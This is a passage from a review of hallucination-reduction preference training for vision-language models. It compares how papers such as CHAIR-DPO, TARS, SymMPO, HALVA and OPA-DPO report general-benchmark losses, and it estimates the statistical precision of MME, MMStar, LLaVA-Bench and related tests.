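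- **SymMPO.** Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, match each image with a similar one. The good answer for one image is the rejected answer for the other.
- **HDPO.** Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, provoke three kinds of error to get rejected answers. They hide the most relevant parts of the image, make the model continue long descriptions, or put false statements in the question.
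- **OPA-DPO.** Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, have GPT-4V correct the model's answers and fine-tune the model on the corrections before preference training.
- **Severity-aware DPO.** Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, ask whether DPO works better when it takes account of how serious each hallucination is.

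The table records what each team reported. For HDPO and OPA-DPO it covers the main text only.

| Method | General benchmarks | Was the base model run under the same evaluator? | Where the paper states a fall | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | MME, SEED-Bench, MMMU, ScienceQA, AI2D | Not stated; base scores differ from the original LLaVA-1.5 paper | General scores: table and running text | None |
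| TARS | LLaVA-Bench, SEED-Bench (both in the appendix) | Not stated; base scores differ from the original LLaVA-1.5 paper | No fall reported | None |
| SymMPO | MMStar | Implied, not stated | No fall reported | None |
| HDPO | MM-Vet, in one sentence without a score | No scores to compare | Coverage: running text | None |
| OPA-DPO | None | Yes, on hallucination tests | Coverage: running text | None |
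| Severity-aware DPO | None | Yes, on hallucination tests | POPE and coverage: abstract | None |

### The general scores in the four papers that mention them

Compagnoni and colleagues report the fullest set of general tests. Besides MME and SEED-Bench, they used MMMU (college-level questions with images), ScienceQA (science questions) and AI2D (questions about diagrams). They trained two base models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer LLaVA-MORE-8B, which is built on Llama 3.1, and tried β at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The scores below are for 0.2, which reduced hallucination most on AMBER.

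| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after | Change | LLaVA-MORE-8B, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1474.3 → 1518.8 | +44.5 | 1531.5 → 1412.6 | −118.9 |
| MME cognition | 314.6 → 375.0 | +60.4 | 353.3 → 335.4 | −17.9 |
| SEED-Bench, all | 61.6 → 60.7 | −0.9 | 64.1 → 64.1 | 0.0 |
| MMMU | 34.2 → 35.2 | +1.0 | 39.4 → 36.8 | −2.6 |
| ScienceQA | 69.0 → 69.3 | +0.3 | 76.3 → 74.2 | −2.1 |
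| AI2D | 56.4 → 54.7 | −1.7 | 61.8 → 59.0 | −2.8 |

The same method raised one model's MME score and lowered the other's. LLaVA-MORE's perception score fell by more than the 101.3 points that Qiu and colleagues list for the BPO-trained LLaVA-1.5, and it fell nearly as much at the other two β settings (114.2 and 117.5 points). LLaVA-MORE's overall SEED-Bench score did not change, so the loss would not have been visible if the team had reported only SEED-Bench.

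The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell by similar amounts in both models, from 35.0 to 14.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 38.4 to 14.2 per cent for LLaVA-MORE, so a larger cut in hallucination does not explain the difference between them. The frequency of weight updates during training could matter. Both runs had the same peak learning rate and a similar number of pairs (70,000 and 77,000), but LLaVA-1.5 was updated after every 64 pairs and LLaVA-MORE after every 16. One pass through the data therefore changed LLaVA-MORE's weights more than four times as often. Compagnoni and colleagues did not test whether this caused the losses.

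The paper discusses the losses in its main text and calls them "more than acceptable" given the drop in hallucination. But its introduction says the method reduces hallucinations "without degrading the original capabilities" of the model. That is true of LLaVA-1.5 on most of these tests, but not of LLaVA-MORE. The abstract does not mention general ability.

TARS reports better general scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.9 to 67.2 on LLaVA-Bench and from 32.4 to 38.7 per cent accuracy on SEED-Bench. Standard DPO on the same 4,800 pairs reached 64.6 and 37.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method strengthens general understanding, especially reasoning. Their figures contradict the claim about reasoning, which improved by 3.9 points, less than conversation (4.1) or detailed description (4.2).

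The SEED-Bench result has a more serious problem, because the base score of 32.4 is about half of what other teams measured for this model (58.6 in the LLaVA-1.5 paper and 61.6 in the CHAIR-DPO paper). It is even below the 37.5 per cent that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored on the image questions in the MMStar paper with the images withheld. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the low score. They may have used an unusual subset of questions, or their program may have failed to read many of the answers. If the program failed, the gain of 6.3 points could mean only that the trained model's answers were easier for it to read. The result is therefore weak evidence that TARS improved the model's vision.

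Liu and colleagues developed SymMPO in response to a mathematical objection to mDPO. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels in ordinary DPO, but mDPO's image-preference term involves two different images, so $Z(x)$ and $Z(x')$ differ and do not cancel. mDPO leaves them out anyway. SymMPO avoids the problem by always comparing two answers to the same image.

The only general benchmark in the SymMPO paper is MMStar, which Liu and colleagues count among their five hallucination benchmarks. They trained SymMPO, standard DPO and their own version of mDPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.3 per cent on MMStar before training, 33.4 after DPO, 34.2 after mDPO and 34.8 after SymMPO. The 13B model scored 33.1 before training, 33.0 after DPO, 35.0 after mDPO and 35.2 after SymMPO. The only drop, 0.1 points for the 13B model after DPO, is too small to be meaningful.

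The best MMStar score for the 7B model, 36.2, came from a version of SymMPO without the anchor term that the full method shares with mDPO. That version hallucinated in 59.4 per cent of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 42.7 per cent for full SymMPO and 56.2 per cent for the base model. So the higher general score did not come with fewer hallucinations, and the ranking of these versions depends on which benchmark a paper reports.

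HDPO's general result is "a slight improvement" on MM-Vet, which Fu and colleagues report in a single sentence without a score. They say they expected no more because they had trained only on image descriptions. Without the score, readers cannot judge whether the improvement exceeds the noise of a 218-question test graded by a GPT model.

### The study of severity-aware training

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad ran no general benchmark, but they were plainer than the other teams about the side effects they measured. They started with 8,386 preference pairs released by the HSA-DPO team, whose earlier method accounts for the severity of errors. In these data, a minor error counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a major one as 3, and the severity $S$ of a rejected answer is the average over its errors.

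They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways. Two used the released pairs directly, one with standard DPO and one with HSA-DPO, which weights the log-probability of the rejected answer by its severity. For the other two, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini first checked every pair, and a pair passed if either judge approved it. LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the chosen answers in the failed pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the repairs. This left 8,062 pairs when the judges had only written instructions and 7,874 when they also had two worked examples. The loss for these two runs was

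$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta-\lambda\frac{S}{3}\right)\right)\right],$$

where Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The model must therefore separate the two answers by a wider margin when the rejected one contains serious errors. But with β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the margin is tiny. Even for the most severe errors it shifts the input to σ by only 0.05, which raises the loss at the first step from 0.69 to 0.72. It would be surprising if so small a change made much difference, and the results of the four runs are indeed close.

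| Model | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object (%) | AMBER: hallucination rate (%) | AMBER: coverage (%) | POPE adversarial: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.00 | 35.90 | 51.70 | 84.18 |
| Standard DPO | 37.67 | 25.20 | 49.90 | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 25.10 | 50.00 | 83.91 |
| Severity margin, judges without examples | 36.00 | 25.50 | 49.60 | 83.87 |
| Severity margin, judges with two examples | 40.33 | 26.90 | 50.40 | missing |

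Every trained version hallucinated less in its descriptions but mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present in the image. On POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that are likely to fool a model, the base model had the highest F1 score. The trained models were more often right when they said "yes" (precision rose from 89.92 to between 90.25 and 90.70 per cent), but they missed more objects (recall fell from 79.13 to between 78.07 and 78.33 per cent).

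These POPE differences are very small. The standard adversarial set has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes", and the published percentages are consistent with that size. If that set was used, standard DPO missed about 16 more objects than the base model and made about 12 fewer false detections, for a net loss of four correct answers. Alqahtani and colleagues warn against treating such differences as established, since they trained each version only once and have no error estimates. They also note that their runs differ in data, loss and number of pairs at once, so the results cannot show which of these mattered.

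Their abstract gives both the lower coverage and the POPE scores. No other abstract in the selection mentions a decline. Yang and colleagues, for example, write in the OPA-DPO paper that POPE accuracy "remains the same", although their table shows it falling from 84.93 to 82.60 per cent for the 7B model, which is about 70 fewer correct answers on the 3,000 questions.

### Which tests are missing, and why

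The six papers overlap far more in their hallucination tests than in their general tests. All six use AMBER, and five use Object HalBench. SEED-Bench is the only general benchmark that appears in two of the papers, and their SEED-Bench scores for the same base model differ by 29 points. MME appears only in the CHAIR-DPO paper, which gives the perception and cognition totals but not the scores for the 14 subtasks, so readers cannot tell whether LLaVA-MORE's 119-point drop came from reading, counting or recognising celebrities.

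None of the six papers reports MMBench, GQA or TextVQA scores in its main text, and the appendices of the CHAIR-DPO, TARS, SymMPO and severity-aware papers do not add them. The missing GQA scores matter most, because the largest loss that Qiu and colleagues list was on GQA. A TextVQA score would have been a natural check for SymMPO, because some of its training questions came from TextVQA.

Of the six papers, only CHAIR-DPO and TARS explicitly claim to preserve general ability, and only they report more than one general benchmark. This is partly good practice, since such a claim needs evidence. But the published scores may also come disproportionately from models that kept their general ability, because researchers whose model did badly would have little reason to make the claim. Six papers are too few to tell how strong this effect is, and CHAIR-DPO is a partial counterexample because it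 reports LLaVA-MORE's losses alongside the claim.

Papers can leave a test out for several innocent reasons. A paper that claims only to reduce hallucination, as the OPA-DPO and severity-aware papers do, does not strictly need general scores. Researchers also tend to reuse the benchmarks of the methods they want to beat, so gaps in one paper carry over to the next. Page limits can push general scores into an appendix, as in the TARS paper, but they do not explain scores that are missing from the appendix too.

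Cost justifies leaving out some tests but not others. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet need a paid GPT judge, and Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 on one of their hallucination benchmarks to save money. Alqahtani and colleagues trained on a single rented GPU and did not complete all their planned evaluations. But a simple program can mark GQA and TextVQA, and it can read nearly all of LLaVA's answers on MMBench. Teams that could afford to train several models and have GPT-4 grade their answers could probably have afforded these tests too.

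Teams may have left out unfavourable scores, but nothing in the six papers proves it. A team that ran GQA, saw a large drop and left it out would publish the same tables as a team that never ran it. A missing score is therefore not evidence of a loss, and the published scores, which are mostly favourable, do not show what the missing ones would be.

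## What other researchers found when they tested the released models

Three research groups have taken released models trained from LLaVA-1.5 and run general benchmarks that the models' original papers left out, each as part of a paper on a rival method. Most of the losses they found average less than four percentage points per test, and the groups disagree on whether some models lost anything at all. None of them ran GQA, so their results can't confirm or refute the large GQA loss that Qiu and colleagues report for the BPO-trained model.

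### HA-DPO and EOS under the LLaVA-1.5 protocol

Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, tested the HA-DPO weights as a comparison for their own model, HALVA. HALVA's loss penalises only the invented phrases in an answer and includes a separate KL term to limit divergence from the base model. They also tested EOS, which trains a model to end its answers in time, without preference pairs. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation protocol, ran every test three times and averaged the scores. An asterisk in the table marks a fall that passes their significance test.

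| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | HA-DPO | EOS | HALVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 77.6 (−0.9)* | 77.6 (−0.9)* | 78.5 (0.0) |
| TextVQA | 58.3 | 56.7 (−1.6)* | 55.2 (−3.1)* | 58.2 (−0.04) |
| MME perception | 1510.7 | 1502.6 (−8.1) | 1424.4 (−86.3)* | 1527.0 (+16.3) |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 30.7 (−0.4) | 31.4 (+0.3) | 32.1 (+1.0) |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 65.4 | 66.2 (+0.8) | 65.8 (+0.4) | 67.2 (+1.8) |

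EOS scores 86.3 points below the base model on MME. The paper reports this loss as 102.6 points, which is actually the gap between EOS's score and HALVA's.

HA-DPO's MME score matches the one its developers published, so the two teams agree on that test. The losses on VQAv2 and TextVQA are new information, because the developers ran neither. To decide which falls were real, Sarkar and colleagues used this rule:

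$$\Delta=p_1-p_2,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}},\qquad \text{significant if }\ \Delta-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}>0$$

Here $p_1$ is the base model's score as a fraction of the maximum, $p_2$ is the trained model's, and $n$ is the number of questions. VQAv2 has 107,394 questions, so any fall above 0.25 points counts as significant. HA-DPO's fall of 0.9 points, equivalent to about 970 fewer correct answers, is well above that. TextVQA has 5,000 questions, which puts the threshold at 1.37 points. HA-DPO's fall there is only just significant, at 1.5 points from the base score of 58.2 used in the calculation. The formula includes the sampling error of only one of the two scores. If it included both and treated them as independent, the threshold would be about 1.9 points and the TextVQA fall would not be significant.

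HA-DPO's drops on MME and MM-Vet do not pass the test. All three of EOS's drops pass, which shows that training against hallucination can lower general scores even when it uses no preference pairs. HALVA's gains do not pass the same test for increases, so the results support the claim that HALVA kept its general ability on these benchmarks, but not that it improved.

The paper also gives scores for the four of MME's ten perception subtasks that concern objects (existence, count, position and colour). HA-DPO's combined score on these four fell from 648.3 to 618.3, mainly because of counting (155.0 to 133.3) and colour (170.0 to 158.3). Its total fell by only 8.1 points, so it must have gained about 22 on the other six. The losses came in skills close to those the training was meant to improve. Each subtask has only 60 questions, though, and one changed answer can move a score by 5 points,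 so five answers could account for the whole counting loss. HALVA's MME gain came entirely from the four object subtasks, where its score rose by 16.7 points, while its score on the other six fell by 0.4.

Sarkar and colleagues attribute the losses to how far training moved each model from the base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They plotted KL divergence from the base model against accuracy on general questions. HALVA stayed close, while HA-DPO and EOS diverged much further and scored lower. This fits their explanation, but three trained models are weak evidence for it. HALVA's training penalised KL divergence directly, so it was expected to stay close. The models also differ in their training data and losses, either of which could have caused both the divergence and the lower accuracy.

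None of these tests covers MME cognition, where HA-DPO's developers reported a loss from an unusually high base score of 355.71. However, *Re-Align* (2025), a paper on another preference method, reports 357.85 for the same base model, along with familiar scores for MME perception (1510.28) and TextVQA (58.18). HA-DPO's base score therefore seems normal for at least one common way of running the test, which makes the cognition loss more credible than it looked, although a change in a handful of answers could still explain it.

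### Summed losses in the OViP evaluation

*OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more of the released models on TextVQA, MMStar, RealWorldQA (questions about real-world photographs, many taken from vehicles) and CV-Bench (questions about counting, spatial relations, depth and distance). It reports the sum of each model's changes in accuracy from LLaVA-1.5 across the four tests, so dividing by four gives the average change per test. The last column below shows the change on LLaVA-Bench, which *OViP* counts as a hallucination benchmark and grades with GPT-4o.

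| Released model | Size | Total change, four tests | Average per test | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 7B | −11.59 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| HALVA | 7B | −7.36 | −1.8 | +1.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 7B | −6.74 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| OPA-DPO | 7B | −11.82 | −3.0 | +7.6 |
| HALVA | 13B | −5.45 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 13B | −15.25 | −3.8 | +2.1 |

All six models lost accuracy overall, but five gained on LLaVA-Bench. At 7B, OPA-DPO had both the largest gain on LLaVA-Bench and the largest loss on the accuracy tests. Qiu and colleagues reported the same split for the BPO-trained model, which gained on LLaVA-Bench but lost on GQA and SEED-Bench. Reporting only LLaVA-Bench would make both the 7B OPA-DPO model and the BPO model look better than their base models.

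The first version of the OViP paper gives only total scores for the four tests, so OPA-DPO's loss of 11.82 points could be four losses of about three points or one much larger loss. Results from other papers narrow the possibilities a little. RLAIF-V's developers reported a gain of 2.1 points on MMStar. If Liu and colleagues saw the same gain, RLAIF-V must have lost 8.8 points in total on the other three tests, an average of 2.9 on each. If HA-DPO lost 1.6 points on TextVQA, as it did under the LLaVA-1.5 protocol, it lost about 10 in total on the other three. HA-DPO did badly on counting in MME, and CV-Bench also includes counting, so a loss on CV-Bench would not be surprising.

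### The disagreement over HALVA

HALVA's developers found almost no loss of general ability, whereas Liu and colleagues found that scores on four tests fell by a combined 7.36 points for the 7B model and 5.45 for the 13B model. Both findings could be correct, because HALVA's developers had run only one of those tests, TextVQA. If the 7B model's TextVQA score barely moved in both evaluations, nearly all of its loss came from MMStar, RealWorldQA and CV-Bench, at an average of about 2.4 points each. Poorer counting probably doesn't explain the loss, since HALVA's counting score on MME rose from 155.0 to 165.0.

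The two teams may also have run TextVQA differently. The LLaVA-1.5 protocol includes text-recognition output with each question, but the first version of the OViP paper does not give the prompts or code for its four general tests. Without the recognised text, a model has to rely more on its own reading, so poor reading that the text would have made up for could lower its score.

Both teams ran AMBER's 14,216 yes/no questions on the same released models. AMBER is a hallucination test rather than a general benchmark, but the two sets of results show how much a model's score can depend on how it is evaluated.

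| Model | F1, Sarkar and colleagues | F1, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.7 | 85.5 |
| HA-DPO | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| HALVA | 83.4 | 86.5 |

HALVA improves on the base model by 8.7 points in one evaluation and 1.0 in the other. The gains differ partly because Sarkar and colleagues took the base score from the AMBER paper but ran the trained models themselves. That cannot explain the 7.3-point difference between the two teams' scores for HA-DPO, since both tested its weights.

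A technical mismatch could also have lowered the OViP scores. The OViP team used a copy of LLaVA-1.5 converted for Hugging Face's Transformers library, while HALVA's developers worked from the original release. If the team ran the released models through different code from the base model, small differences in image preparation or prompts could have lowered all the released models' scores. Consistent with this, all four released 7B models lost at least 6.7 points in total, while none of the models the team trained on preferences itself lost more than 3.9. But the team's own models also had different training data, which could equally explain the gap.

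Both teams found that HALVA-7B scored higher than the base model on LLaVA-Bench and mentioned more of the objects in AMBER's images (53.0 per cent against 51.0 in one evaluation, 52.9 against 50.0 in the other). They disagree about accuracy on short questions. A separate TextVQA score for HALVA from the OViP evaluation would show whether the teams measured the same ability differently or found losses in different abilities.

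### Smaller changes on MMBench

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) compares several of the same methods on the English and Chinese versions of MMBench. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 64.37 in English and 58.76 in Chinese, and the 13B model scored 67.77 and 63.75. The table shows the changes from those scores.

| Model | Size | MMBench, English | MMBench, Chinese |
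|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 7B | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| POVID | 7B | +0.09 | +2.06 |
| RLAIF-V | 7B | −1.53 | −0.86 |
| OPA-DPO | 7B | +1.36 | −0.34 |
| OPA-DPO | 13B | −0.34 | −0.78 |

Of the 7B models, only RLAIF-V lost points on both versions. Its loss on the English version is close to its average loss of 1.7 points in the OViP evaluation. Its developers had reported a gain on MMStar, even though about a quarter of MMStar's questions come from MMBench.

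HA-DPO and OPA-DPO look much better here than in the OViP evaluation, where they lost about three points per test. Answer format is unlikely to explain the difference, because MMStar and CV-Bench are multiple-choice tests like MMBench. Either the two models lost abilities that MMBench tests less, or something in the OViP evaluation put them at a disadvantage.

The MMBench comparison also includes LLaVA-RLHF, which scored 51.40 on the English version, 13 points below LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-RLHF's developers started from their own instruction-tuned model, LLaVA-SFT, so only a drop from that model's score would count as a regression here.

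Outside researchers have tested RLHF-V and mDPO much less. Sarkar and colleagues list RLHF-V at 585.0 on the four object subtasks of MME, against 590.0 for Muffin. A single answer could produce that difference, and the Muffin score comes from another paper, so the evaluators may differ too. None of the three groups ran mDPO's released weights on a general benchmark, though the OViP team trained its own version on different data.

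### The limits of comparing released weights

All three groups were promoting their own methods, so they had a reason to choose tests and summaries that made rival models look worse. There is no sign that they misreported the rivals' scores. HA-DPO's MME score agrees with its developers' figure, and the MMBench comparison lists OPA-DPO above the paper's own 7B method on the English version. But that comparison ranks methods by their average position on the two versions, so the paper's method ranks first despite coming second on both. The OViP total also favours the team's own model, which gained 0.88 points after one pass through the training data, or about 0.2 per test.

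Some developers are more open about the drops in general scores that their own methods cause. *HII-DPO* (2026), which compares alignment methods on LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and 13B, reports that its own method scores slightly lower on some general benchmarks and says such losses are expected in training against hallucination.

Even a neutral evaluator could not tell from the released weights why a model's scores fell, because each model combines one dataset, one loss function and one training schedule. Yang and colleagues point to a basic difference in the data. HALVA's rejected answers are correct answers with errors inserted, whereas those of HA-DPO and RLAIF-V contain errors that a model made itself. HALVA was also trained for one pass through about 21,500 examples, while RLAIF-V was trained for four rounds. OPA-DPO's lower scores could even have come from the fine-tuning stage before DPO.

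Sarkar and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause when they retrained HA-DPO on HALVA's data. The retrained model scored 1508.9 on MME, only 1.8 points below the base model, compared with 8.1 points below for the released version. But it also lost most of the reduction in hallucination. Of the objects mentioned in its image descriptions, 14.6 per cent were invented, compared with 11.0 per cent for the released version and 15.4 per cent for the base model. The researchers also retuned β and the learning rate, so the data were not the only thing that changed. They did not report the retrained model's scores on VQAv2 or TextVQA, the two tests on which they had found the released version's losses to be statistically significant.

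## How small a change the benchmarks can detect

Most of the changes reported so far are smaller than four percentage points. On some of these benchmarks, a different set of equally good questions, a different GPT judge or a change in how the model phrases its answers could each shift the score by that much, even if the model's ability stayed the same.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its developers could have written. Sarkar and colleagues' significance test uses the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a model that answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly. This is the typical distance between the model's score and what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers about 33 per cent of MMStar's 1,500 questions correctly, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. On GQA, where the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation uses 12,578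 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points.

The smallest change MMBench can detect depends on the version. *MM-LIMA* (2023) reports 2,974 questions in an early release, compared with 3,217 in the revised one. Many papers score only the development questions, which number 1,292 according to *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). The standard error is 0.9 points on either full set and 1.3 on the development questions. CircularEval turns those 1,292 questions into 4,876 by shifting the answer options. Copies of the same question are not independent, so treating them as if they were would give a misleadingly low standard error of 0.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered questions of this kind.

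If the base model and the trained model had answered separate sets of questions, both scores would contribute error, and a change would have to exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. On MMStar that is 3.4 points. But the two models answer the same questions, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. Suppose training turns $b$ right answers into wrong ones and $c$ wrong answers into right ones. Then

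$$\text{change}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores, so it matters much less whether the sample happened to be easy or hard.

RLAIF-V's net gain on MMStar is about 32 answers. If training turned 91 wrong answers right and 59 right answers wrong, that gain is 2.6 standard errors and hard to dismiss as chance. If it turned 266 wrong answers right and 234 right answers wrong, the gain is only 1.4 standard errors. The gain falls below two standard errors when more than about 260 answers change. A table of average scores shows the net gain but not the total number of changed answers, so readers cannot do this calculation unless the researchers publish both counts.

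Without the counts, a rule of thumb is that the threshold for a detectable change is about 2 standard errors of a single model's score, rather than 2.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on the same questions and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference was about equal to that of a single model's score. Sarkar and colleagues' test, which includes only one model's error, comes close to this rule. Wang's examples are coding and mathematics tests, not questions about images. A base model and its lightly trained copy may agree more than a typical pair, in which case even smaller changes would be detectable.

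| Benchmark | Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B score | Standard error | Threshold, independent results | Threshold, typical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 107,394 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SEED-Bench, images only | about 14,000 | 66.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| GQA | 12,578 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 58.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| MMBench, development set | 1,292 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
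| MM-Vet | 218 | 31.1 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 60 | 65.4 | 6.1 | 17.0 | 12.0 |

Several of the score changes reported earlier are smaller than these thresholds. The MMStar gains of RLAIF-V and SymMPO, between 1.2 and 2.1 points, are all below the threshold of 2.4. That all four changes were gains is still some evidence against a general loss, though all four were measured on the same 1,500 questions. In the MMBench comparison of released models, the largest loss was 1.53 points, below the threshold even for the full question set (about 1.7). HA-DPO's gain of 0.17 points in that comparison is compatible with a true loss of two points.

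The losses in the OViP evaluation are harder to attribute to sampling. RealWorldQA has 765 questions and CV-Bench has 2,638, so the threshold for the sum of the four changes is about 4.9 points. All six released models lost more than that. The models that the OViP team itself trained on preferences lost at most 3.9 points, which is below the threshold.

Repeating an evaluation does not remove this kind of error, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang distinguishes it from the noise in a model's answers, which averaging over runs does reduce. When one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the gap is unreliable even if each model would give the same answers on every run. Averaging over checkpoints can still help in a training experiment, because scores also vary randomly from one checkpoint to the next. In one of Wang's coding examples, averaging over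 five consecutive checkpoints raised a difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

The more scores a paper reports, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to change by chance. With twelve independent comparisons, as many as in the CHAIR-DPO table of general scores, the probability of at least one "significant" change is 46 per cent even when nothing has really changed. When the developers of *evalci* (2026), a program for analysing such results, re-examined a public comparison of several models and corrected for this, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Published error bars can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

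### MME as a general test and a hallucination test

Some researchers use part of MME to measure hallucination. Sarkar and colleagues use the existence, count, position and colour subtasks, which they call MME-Hall. Fu and colleagues count 240 questions in these four subtasks, 11 per cent of the 2,114 perception questions, but the subtasks account for 800 of the 2,000 perception points. Each of these questions therefore counts about five times as much towards the perception score as a question from another perception subtask.

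A rise in the total perception score can hide a loss on some subtasks. HALVA-13B gained 13.9 points in perception, which Sarkar and colleagues count as maintained or improved general ability. But it gained 31.7 points on the four object subtasks, so it must have lost a combined 17.8 points on the other six.

That hidden loss may be noise, because MME scores are less precise than one would expect from 2,114 questions. An image is worth 200 points if the model gets both questions right, 50 if it gets one and nothing if it gets neither, and the subtask score is the average over images. Fu and colleagues list subtask results for a LLaVA model with a perception score of 1531. Under this scoring rule, those results imply a standard error of about 31 points for the perception score. Most of it comes from the object subtasks, which have 30 images each, and from text recognition, which has 20. For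 the six subtasks on which HALVA-13B scored lower, the standard error is about 20 points, which is more than the loss. Sarkar and colleagues treat the perception score as a simple proportion of 2,114 questions, which gives a standard error of only 19 points for the whole score.

With a standard error of 31 points and the overlap that Wang found typical, a change in perception has to reach about 60 points to be distinguishable from noise. HA-DPO's loss of 8 and HALVA-7B's gain of 16 are far below that threshold, while the losses of EOS (86), the BPO-trained model (101) and LLaVA-MORE after CHAIR-DPO (119) exceed it. For cognition, the same calculation gives a standard error of 21 and a threshold of about 42, about the same as HA-DPO's loss of 41.78 on LLaVA-1.5.

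A model can also gain points on MME by losing a bias towards "yes", as MiniGPT-4's results suggested. Suppose a model answers "yes" to both questions about an image but gives "yes" a higher probability on the question where it is correct. A general shift towards "no" can then correct the wrong answer and leave the right one unchanged, which raises the image's score from 50 to 200 even though the model's perception hasn't improved. Too large a shift lowers the score, because the model starts to answer "no" about things that are there.

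LLaVA-1.5 does say "yes" too often on some questions. On HallusionBench, a test with many visual illusions and charts, Sarkar and colleagues found that the 7B model said "yes" 31 percentage points more often than it should have. The excess was 26 points for HA-DPO and 17 for HALVA, and of these two methods only HALVA raised the MME score. This fits the explanation but does not establish it. Separate accuracies for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no" would show whether a model had improved on both or had only replaced one kind of error with the other.

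### LLaVA-Bench and disagreements over the same model

LLaVA-Bench is the least precise test in the table. Its standard error of 6.1 points is calculated as if each answer were either right or wrong, so it probably overstates the error of a graded score. But the 60 questions share 24 images, so they are not fully independent, which increases the error. Gains of 1 or 2 points on this benchmark, such as HALVA's, are very weak evidence of improvement.

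LLaVA-Bench scores also depend on who runs the evaluation. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 65.4 in its own paper and in Sarkar and colleagues' evaluation, 63.8 in Qiu and colleagues' paper and 57.2 in the OViP paper. Qiu and colleagues used the official scripts with GPT-4 as the judge, whereas the OViP paper used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 8.2-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is larger than any LLaVA-Bench gain in the OViP paper's evaluation of released models. The change of judge may not explain the whole gap, because the OViP evaluation also used a converted copy of the model.

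Changes measured within one evaluation agree much better than raw scores do. HALVA-7B gained 1.8 points with one judge and 1.4 with the other, and HA-DPO gained 0.8 and 0.1. A stricter judge seems to have lowered the base and trained models' scores by similar amounts, so the gains stayed similar even though the raw scores from the two judges can't be compared.

A judge can also make systematic mistakes. Liu and colleagues give examples from MMHal-Bench in which a text-only GPT-4 Turbo, given only a list of the image's contents, graded answers wrongly. They therefore replaced it with GPT-4o. The original LLaVA-Bench procedure has a similar weakness, because its judge is given a description instead of the image.

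It is less clear whether the judge favours longer answers. The BPO-trained model gained 6.7 points, and its coverage on AMBER rose from 51.0 to 58.4 per cent, so it was evidently mentioning more. That is consistent with a preference for longer answers. But OPA-DPO's 7B model gained 7.6 points while its coverage fell from 50.0 to 45.2 per cent. If its LLaVA-Bench answers became shorter, such a preference cannot explain its gain. Coverage is only a rough proxy for length, and average word counts reported with the ratings would be better evidence.

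Scores for the same model can differ even when no GPT model does the grading. AMBER, for example, matches words in a description against lists of objects. Qiu and colleagues report 33.6 per cent coverage for HA-DPO, but Sarkar and colleagues measured 49.8 and Liu and colleagues 49.4, both by running the released weights. Qiu and colleagues list their figure among reference results they mark as not directly comparable. A reader who compared it with the base score of 51.0 would conclude that HA-DPO's model had stopped mentioning a third of the objects it used to mention, but the measured loss is about one percentage point.

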